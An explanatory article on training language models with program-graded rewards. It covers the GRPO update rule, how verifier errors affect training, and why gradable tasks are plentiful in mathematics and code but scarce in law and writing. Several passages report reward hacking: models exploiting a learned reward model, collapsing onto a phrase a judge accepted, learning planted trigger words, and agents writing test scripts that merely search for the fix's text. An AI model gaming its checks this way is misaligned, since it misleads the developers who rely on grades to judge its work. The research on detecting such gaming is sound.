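# Uneven Supply of Automatically Verifiable Tasks for Training AI Across Domains

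## How models are trained on tasks that a program can grade

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a task, and a program or other fixed check grades the attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts with good grades more likely. Since 2025, RLVR has been a main stage in building "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

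The method needs tasks that a program can grade reliably, which are plentiful in mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering but scarce in law, writing, research judgment and strategy. Many people therefore predicted that models would improve much faster at mathematics and coding than at legal drafting or business planning.

RLVR happens late in a model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training, which *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides into three types. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples. In preference tuning, it is optimized to score well on a learned measure of what people like. In RLVR, a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check provides the score.

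### The parts of a task and the training loop

A training task consists of a prompt, an environment and a verifier. The prompt states the problem. The environment is whatever the model can act on while it works, and the verifier turns the finished attempt into a number, the reward. In a bug-fixing task the prompt describes the fault, the environment holds the faulty source code, and the verifier is a set of unit tests that the repaired code must pass. A school mathematics problem needs almost no environment: the model writes text, and the verifier compares the final number with a stored answer. (Practitioners often use "environment" loosely for the whole package.)

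The name RLVR comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and replaced its learned reward model with a verification function. For a prompt x and a completion y, the function v(x, y) equals a constant α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise; they set α to 10. Training then maximizes the average of

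v(x, y) − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the model at the start, and β sets the price of drifting. Their task set was small by later standards, about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a short script can check, such as a word limit. On their 8-billion-parameter model this raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. Lambert and colleagues did not present the idea as wholly new, and pointed to earlier work that had used answer matching for mathematics alone.

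The loop itself is short:

1. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times. Its sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier grades every attempt.
3. An update rule raises the probability of the attempts that scored well and lowers the probability of the others.
4. The updated model attempts the next batch.

A question with a stored answer is enough to train on, because the model learns from the grade alone, without a written solution or an explanation of what went wrong. This training takes a lot of computation. For each update in one of the best-known runs, described below, the model produced 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and the run lasted 10,400 updates.

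### A worked example

The most widely used update rule of 2025 was group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.) Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the whole group of attempts at the same question as the yardstick. Each attempt receives an advantage:

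advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from the failures towards the passes.

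The same arithmetic for other results shows how the rule weights surprise:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem produces a large update, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. The update applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so a clumsy or even mistaken step in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. These errors average out only over many attempts. A cap on the benefit from changing a token's probability (the "clip") and the KL penalty keep any single update from going too far. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human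 Feedback* (2025) describes the overall effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest.

The first and last rows of the table matter most for the supply of tasks. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) With a true success rate of 25%, all eight attempts get the same result in about 10% of groups. With a success rate of 1%, they do in more than 90%.

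One remedy is to keep sampling until a problem has produced at least one pass and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 for a success rate p, which is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 100 at p = 0.01 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. *DAPO* (2025) uses less compute by discarding problems whose attempts all pass or all fail and drawing new ones until the batch is full. It also found that the share of problems the model always solves keeps growing during training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding limits training to a narrow range of medium-difficulty problems, and gives hard problems more attempts instead. None of these methods helps with a problem that the model never solves.

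Whether a task is useful thus depends on the model and how capable it is at the time. A large stock of gradable problems can become too easy as the model improves, so developers have to look for harder ones. A field can also have thousands of gradable problems but none at the right difficulty.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Before RLVR, the reward usually came from a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people read a Reddit post and two summaries, then picked the better summary. Researchers trained a reward model on these choices to predict the odds that a labeler would favor a given summary. They then trained the language model using the reward model to score each attempt in place of the labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions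 with human feedback* (2022) applied the procedure to instructions of all kinds. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

Unlike a grading program, RLHF can supply a reward for anything people can compare, including a condolence letter or a business plan. Its drawback is that the reward is a prediction, made by a model trained on only a finite number of comparisons.

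Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training relies on such a predictor for a long time. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the large one, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they modeled the gold reward as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to each setting (not the α and β above). The first term dominates early in training and the second dominates later.

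Selection is part of the reason. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, picking the highest-scoring answers favors those whose errors raised their scores. But Gao and colleagues point out that well-behaved random error would only slow the gains, not reverse them. The decline must have another cause, plausibly that the language model moves towards kinds of answers that the comparisons never covered, where the reward model's scores are a poor guide to quality.

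Collecting more comparisons increases the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that this gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about 40%. Once the model reaches that maximum, letting it drift further risks making it worse. Their gold standard was again a large reward model, so both results describe using one model's judgments in place of another's, and people may be less consistent than either model.

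An answer matcher applies the same rule to the millionth attempt as to the first, however strange the reasoning before the answer, so it does not become less reliable on unfamiliar outputs. That makes long training possible, but a model's performance can still fall while it trains on program-graded rewards. Lambert and colleagues found that reducing the penalty for drifting from the starting model usually lowered the average score across their full set of tests. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

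### How graded tasks became a main stage of training

Two months before *Tülu 3* gave the method its name, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. Its accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose steadily with the amount of training and with the time the model spent thinking. Human raters much preferred an early version of o1 to its predecessor for mathematics and coding, but not for some language tasks. The announcement did not describe the training tasks or how OpenAI graded them.

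In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a pretrained model with GRPO on problems that a rule could grade, without the usual step of imitating human solutions. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, the final answer had to match the stored one, or the code had to pass its test cases. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between markers. Neither part graded the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor, and during training the model began to check its own work and try other approaches. The computing for this run cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the pretrained model.

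Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited through reward hacking during large-scale training. In reward hacking, the trained model gains reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken much computation and complicated the process. Their choice limited the mathematics in the training data to problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. They left out proofs because correctness was too difficult to determine.

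The first model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To make the finished R1, the team added training to imitate curated examples and a second round of reinforcement learning, which used learned reward models for general requests. They used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer use made reward hacking more likely. In one run shown in an appendix, the "helpfulness" reward model's score rose while performance on competitive programming fell. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern earlier, and here it appeared during the development of a leading model.

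*The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that essentially every other major developer released a reasoning model soon after R1, though the method still applied mainly to mathematics and code at the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review that Willison (2025) quoted. Pass-or-fail rewards with GRPO remain a standard setup for research, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

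R1's test scores offer early evidence of how training on graded tasks affects other abilities. The stage devoted to reasoning raised AIME accuracy from 59% to 74% but hardly improved results on two tests of everyday requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 50.1 to 55.8, and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. In the final stage, which used preference rewards, AIME gained less than two points, while AlpacaEval rose to 87.6 and ArenaHard to 92.3. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard gains may overstate the improvement, because training and testing partly measured the same preferences. A judge model scores both tests, and the helpfulness reward model was trained on judgments from a language model prompted in ArenaHard's format.

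Guo and colleagues expected machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate, and gave writing as an example of a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks they relied on human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Developers have since tried substitutes for a verifier, such as rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge model marks. This raises the question of whether abilities that no program can grade stay roughly where imitation and a little preference training leave them, or whether progress on mathematics and code improves them too.

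## What makes a task automatically verifiable

A task is automatically verifiable if a program or other fixed check can grade its results without a person, cheaply, quickly and in close agreement with their true quality. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
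2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the grade follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to a problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Speed and scalability matter because training requires so many grades. The DeepSeek run described earlier produced more than five million attempts. A person grading one per minute would need over 40 working years to finish.

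A continuous reward is the least essential of the five. Most rewards in mathematics and code are pass or fail, and Wei notes that most benchmarks are too. Partial credit helps when a model almost never passes, because pass-or-fail grading then gives nearly every attempt the same zero. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports on 12 models, spanning three years of progress, that attempted the same research-reproduction task. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct result, so there was nothing to score, and a task can look unverifiable only because the models attempting it are weak.

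### Solving and checking

Many tasks are much easier to check than to solve, which Wei calls asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a filled grid is trivial. With a reliable check, even a weak solver can succeed by guessing repeatedly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct as about 1 − e^(−pk), where p is the success rate of a single attempt. If p is 1%, 300 attempts include a correct one about 95% of the time, and it can be identified with the check.

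Preparation can make a task easier to check than to solve, even when it isn't naturally so. Checking the final answer to a competition problem from scratch means solving the problem, but with an answer key it only means comparing two expressions. Reading code to judge whether it works is tedious, but a good test suite can grade each attempt quickly. Someone still has to solve the problem or write the tests, but only once, and the checking program reuses that work for every attempt. Preparation helps less with some tasks, such as naming a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players helps but someone has to look up any name that isn't on it.

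A verifier only has to recognize a good result, so it doesn't need a method for producing one. Karpathy says ordinary software automates what people can specify, while trained models automate what people can verify.

The prepared check also has to match the task. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires at a minimum that the verifier give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a reference solution. This rules out a check that always passes or always fails, but not one that is too loose. If the task is to enter last month's sales in a new spreadsheet, a verifier that tests only whether the spreadsheet exists meets the requirement, but it would also pass an empty spreadsheet. The *UI-Mate* pipeline therefore has a second stage that stress-tests and repairs each verifier.

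### What the trainer can check and what the model can check

Only the trainer has the answer key. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls such material privileged information, and points out that without it, verifying a competition answer is almost as hard as finding one. A model trained on these problems has to work without the key, but it can still look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Kim argues that training strengthens this ability, because a model that notices a wrong solution and backtracks earns more reward. The model's judgment of its own answers is still a learned estimate, though, and can be wrong in cases where the key is right.

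For other tasks, such as a sudoku or a programming task that comes with its tests, the model can run the real check while it works. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests solutions in a loop, depends on problems of this kind. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Nobody needs to know the best answer in advance, because a program can measure any proposed arrangement. Training with an answer key, by contrast, is limited to problems that someone has already solved.

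Many practical tasks fall between these cases. A model that receives only a written description of a program can write its own tests and then search for code that passes them. These tests are a weaker check than the trainer's, because a model that misreads the description may make the same mistake in both the tests and the code.

### Why some tasks are hard to verify

On some tasks, competent judges disagree about which results are good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* formalizes this problem. If the set of acceptable answers depends on differences between people that the verifier cannot observe, any fixed verifier must misgrade some answers, however much computing power it has.

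A goal can also be unclear to the only person whose opinion counts. *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* gives the example of a buyer choosing the best fridge by their own long-term values. Even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best would not be enough, because the buyer could not tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about those values. *Benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks whose goal is known but whose achievement is hard to check.

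Even when people agree on a clear goal, checking whether a result meets it may be too expensive, as when the check needs a laboratory experiment or a day of an expert's time. The check may also come too late, since nobody can grade a five-year forecast today. Or it may be noisy because luck affects the outcome, as when a good business plan fails. More funding reduces the first problem. Using past cases with known outcomes helps with the delay, provided that the model has not already seen those outcomes. Averaging many results reduces random noise, though halving the error takes four times as many results. None of these remedies helps when people disagree about what counts as good.

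Finally, a model may be able to game the check, which is called reward hacking. People and judge models are both unreliable at spotting this, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in terminal and coding tasks so that a program can count how often models take them.

These distinctions help in judging particular tasks. The first four in the table are Wei's examples.

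| Task | What a program can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a sudoku | Everything: the given digits and all 27 rows, columns and boxes | Nothing |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | Everything, by doing the sum | Nothing |
| Propose a healthy diet | Calories and nutrients | Effects on health, which take years to measure and vary between people |
| Write a factually correct essay | Names, dates and figures that appear in a database | Other claims, which can take longer to check than to write |
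| Draft a contract clause | Whether required terms appear | Whether the clause protects the client, on which lawyers may differ and a court may never rule |
| Write a novel | Length, spelling and format | Whether it is good, on which readers disagree |

Checking the 900-digit sum takes as much work as solving it, but the task is automatically verifiable because a computer can do that work almost instantly. An asymmetry between solving and checking matters when solving takes a lot of work. For the tasks in the last four rows, a program can grade only part of what people want, and training on that part alone would reward a nutritionally balanced diet that harms people, or a correctly spelled but tedious novel. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also named writing a novel and planning a Mars mission as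 hard to verify.

### The arithmetic of verifier error

Two error rates measure how closely a pass-or-fail verifier agrees with true quality. The false positive rate is the share of bad attempts it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good attempts it rejects. If the model rarely succeeds, most rewarded attempts can be bad even when the false positive rate is low.

Take 2,000 attempts at hard problems, of which 5%, or 100, are correct. A verifier with a false positive rate of 5% and no false negatives accepts all 100, plus 95 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 195 rewarded attempts, or 51%, are correct. At a success rate of 50%, the same verifier accepts 1,000 correct attempts and 50 wrong ones, so 95% are correct. In general, for success rate s, false positive rate f and false negative rate n, the correct share is

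s(1 − n) ÷ [s(1 − n) + (1 − s)f]

With no false negatives, this gives:

| Success rate | Correct share of rewarded attempts, f = 5% | Correct share of rewarded attempts, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

Harder problems thus need stricter verifiers. But a model can still learn when half of its rewards are mistakes, because training compares good attempts with bad ones. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a good attempt earns 1 − n on average and a bad attempt earns f. The expected gap is therefore

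J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n

which statisticians call Youden's index. In the example J is 0.95 at both success rates.

Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by J divided by that standard deviation. At a success rate of 5%, this difference is 4.6 with a perfect verifier and 3.2 with the verifier that has a 5% false positive rate, so the update still favors good attempts, but less strongly.

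Real verifiers vary widely in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) brings together 58 studies of verifier errors, one of which compared two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. If the language model's error rates stayed the same on problems where 5% of attempts are correct, only 12% of the attempts it rewarded would be correct.

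### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

An error is random if it depends only on whether the attempt is good or bad. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to training with GRPO. In their simplest model, the share b of bad attempts changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every factor is positive while the model produces both good and bad attempts, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad attempts gradually disappear. At zero the model only drifts, and below zero bad attempts take over. Rad and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

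In this idealized account, random errors only slow training down. Real training has a limited budget, so slower training can produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Based on the formula, one possible reason for the lower score with false positives is that they make the rewards vary more when most attempts are bad, and GRPO divides by that variation.

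In other experiments, training tolerated many wrong rewards. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size, from Meta, collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the formula does not predict. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of the groups of attempts kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual attempts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

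Systematic errors depend on some feature of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word, that the model can learn to produce or avoid. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, but also any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of wrong attempts contain it. The false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. But each of those wrong attempts earns a reward, so training makes the word more common. Once every attempt contains it, the same rule accepts everything and J is zero.

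*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic tasks by making the verifier accept wrong answers that contained a trigger, such as a particular word. With a clean verifier, the model solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt. That share was 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", and it leveled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage for the model to learn it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it at the start of training. Similar failures have occurred without planted errors. In a study that used a judge model as the verifier, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge wrongly accepted.

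Some systematic errors are less dangerous because the model does not learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose original tests were too weak. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 training steps. But close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. This reward was concentrated in certain tasks, which could have been identified beforehand by inspecting the tests.

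Wrong reference answers do more harm than random reversals of the reward, which affect good and bad attempts alike, because a wrong answer consistently rewards one particular mistake, often one that the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested earlier reports that models could learn well from data with entirely incorrect answers. In the set they examined, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, which came from a model, were right. After they removed these, training on the rest left the model 8–10% worse at mathematics than training on clean data. In a task of turning questions into database queries, human annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

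Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. The evidence for this is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. That model may have seen many of the test problems before, so some of the apparent tolerance for bad verifiers may not carry over to other models.

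### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for a verifier's errors before a model exploits them. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to do this without human graders. Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning, for instance from 1/2 to 0.5, keeps it correct, so a verifier that rejects the rewrite has produced a false negative. Changing the meaning makes the answer wrong, so a verifier that still accepts it has produced a false positive. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites.

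*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs. Ray generated flawed attempts, such as code that prints the expected output without computing it, and ran each through two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one that was stricter. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured commands to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. When Ray added checks one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false positives in mathematics from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

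The bugs were also easy to exploit. In 94 of 100 trials, a search given only the buggy mathematics verifier's rewards found a passing wrong answer within two tries. When Ray repeatedly selected and altered high-scoring answers, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct. Ray planted the bugs in simple tasks, so these figures show how quickly optimization can exploit a flaw, but not how common such flaws are in practice.

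Ray also tested existing software, including the open-source checker math-verify, which accepted 10 of the 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether math-verify was wrong to accept them depends on the format that the task required. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76% of the 100 responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. On a wider range of formats, its strictness could cause it to reject correct answers.

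## Where gradable tasks exist and what they cost

Mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering had large stocks of gradable tasks before anyone trained language models on them. Mathematics contests keep answer keys to mark thousands of entries consistently. Programming contests, and practice sites such as LeetCode, run each submitted program against hidden test cases. Software projects keep automated tests, which programmers rerun after every change to catch mistakes, and public projects store those tests alongside a record of past fixes. People had built these verifiers for their own purposes, and AI developers only had to collect them. By contrast, a law firm may have thousands of contracts in its archive but no program that can distinguish a good clause from a bad one.

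Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) relied on these stocks to build GURU, an open set of training tasks from six domains, described in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. The mathematics tasks come from three earlier collections, which draw heavily on past contests. The programming tasks come from LeetCode and programming competitions, with some synthetic problems added. Because many collections include problems from the same contests, removing duplicates cut the number of mathematics questions by 27%.

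### From a bug fix to a training task

Software tasks take more work to prepare. On GitHub, the site that hosts most public code, users report problems by opening "issues". A programmer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. When the pull request also adds tests, as many do, the issue, the old code and the tests make up a complete training task. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of issues from 12 Python projects, established this method.

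Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The issue describes the crash, the fix changes a few lines, and a new test runs the program with that date. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it can also grade a model's attempt at the same fix.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, automated the conversion for 20 programming languages:

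1. They search for merged pull requests that resolve an issue and add or change tests.
2. They split each change into a solution patch, which holds the fix, and a test patch.
3. An AI agent works out by trial and error how to install the project, and the pipeline packs the code and all the software it depends on into a container that runs the same way on any machine.
4. The pipeline applies the test patch and runs all the project's tests, then applies the solution patch and runs them again. At least one test must fail the first time and pass the second ("fail-to-pass"). Tests that pass both times ("pass-to-pass") later catch attempts that break something else.
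5. Three judge models read the issue, and the task survives only if all three find it clear enough to work from. The test results must also stay the same over three runs.

Few pull requests survive all of this:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| With tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| In suitable projects | 583,809 |
| Installed, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
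| With a clear issue | 33,049 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 |

About one in 920 candidates becomes a task. The steepest cut, 93%, comes at installation and testing, partly because the agent got a single try at each project and succeeded with only about a fifth of them. More tries would help, since on a smaller set of 103 tasks the best agent installed 27% of projects at the first attempt and 63% within ten.

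Requiring a linked issue removes almost as large a share. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore released more than 120,000 additional tasks for which a model wrote the problem statement from the pull request itself. Of 509 such statements they checked, 23% revealed some detail of the solution, though only 2.4% revealed it outright.

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba produced far more tasks, 807,693 from 33.3 million pull requests. Their agent builds a separate environment for each pull request, with up to 100 rounds of correction, and may write its own test if the existing ones are hard to run. That freedom led to shortcuts, including test scripts that never ran the program and only searched the source code for the text of the fix. Such a script gives different results for the old and new code, but it would also accept a broken repair that contained the right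 words. A language model therefore also inspects each script, and the pipeline rejects any that work this way.

Other methods don't need a past fix. SWE-smith plants bugs in working code, for instance by swapping the two branches of an if-statement or asking a model to introduce a subtle error, and keeps each bug that makes an existing test fail (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). *CodeMidas* (2026), from Xiaomi, starts from source code alone. Its agents write a specification of something the code already does and derive tests from the original code's behavior, which produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases. The supply of these tasks depends on how much working code exists, and there is much more of it than there are well-documented fixes.

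Developers of current models use all these sources. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model released by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, lists public sources including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench V2, as well as tasks mined from GitHub and synthetic tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

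### Open collections by domain

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenSWE, one of the largest open collections, which is built from Python projects. The table compares it with SWE-rebench V2 and the parts of GURU.

| Domain | Collection | Tasks | What grades an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GURU | 54,400 | Match with a stored answer |
| Programming problems | GURU | 18,100 | Test cases |
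| Software engineering | SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079, plus over 120,000 less reliable ones | The project's tests |
| Software engineering | OpenSWE | 45,320, of which about 9,000 passed a quality filter | Tests, some written by an agent |
| Logic puzzles | GURU | 6,300 | Match with a stored answer |
| Questions about tables | GURU | 6,100 | Match with a stored answer |
| Predicting what code does | GURU | 3,700 | Match with a stored answer |
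| Science | GURU | 3,600 | A judge model with a reference answer |
| Law, writing, strategy | None of these | 0 | – |

Cheng and colleagues built the GURU dataset because most earlier work had trained models only on mathematics and code, yet those two domains still make up 79% of the dataset. The team started with 232,000 science questions and kept 3,600.

Removing duplicates and unsuitable questions cut the science set to 31,700, and filtering by difficulty then removed 89% of those. To measure difficulty, Cheng and colleagues had a weak and a strong model attempt each question 16 times. They dropped questions that the weak model solved at least 15 times, questions that the strong model never solved, and questions on which the weak model did better than the strong one. The stored answers to this last group were often wrong. In science, they also required the strong model's success rate to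 exceed the weak one's by at least 50 percentage points, because the judge model's grades were less reliable there. They also cut some large sets by random sampling, so the counts do not measure how many questions exist.

The zero for law, writing and strategy covers only these open collections. AI developers also buy private tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that lawyers, doctors and finance professionals work on contract to design them, write expected solutions and specify the reward, sometimes as a rubric. Paid experts have to create these tasks one at a time, while a pipeline can extract thousands of coding tasks from GitHub.

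### Faulty tests, and passing code that maintainers would reject

Even in software, many of the counted tasks are not worth training on. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 building OpenSWE's environments, or about $20 each, and another $576,000 having models attempt them and selecting the useful ones. The total comes to $163 for each of the roughly 9,000 environments they judged good. Some of the rest were trivial, such as one whose issue named the file and the exact text to change. Others were unsolvable, such as one whose issue specified a check of a full identifier while the test used only the first seven characters. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds that careless construction produces some environments that never run the intended tests.

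Fault rates are easier to find for benchmarks, which people check more carefully than training sets. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 problems kept after three experts reviewed each candidate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5–10% of these were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, since OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

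Most of the faults produce false negatives. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems in one function, and its tests checked all three fixes even though the description covered only one of the problems.

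OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. This explanation also applies to training sets. Other tests were too loose and could pass an incomplete repair. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose insufficient tests as the main fault.

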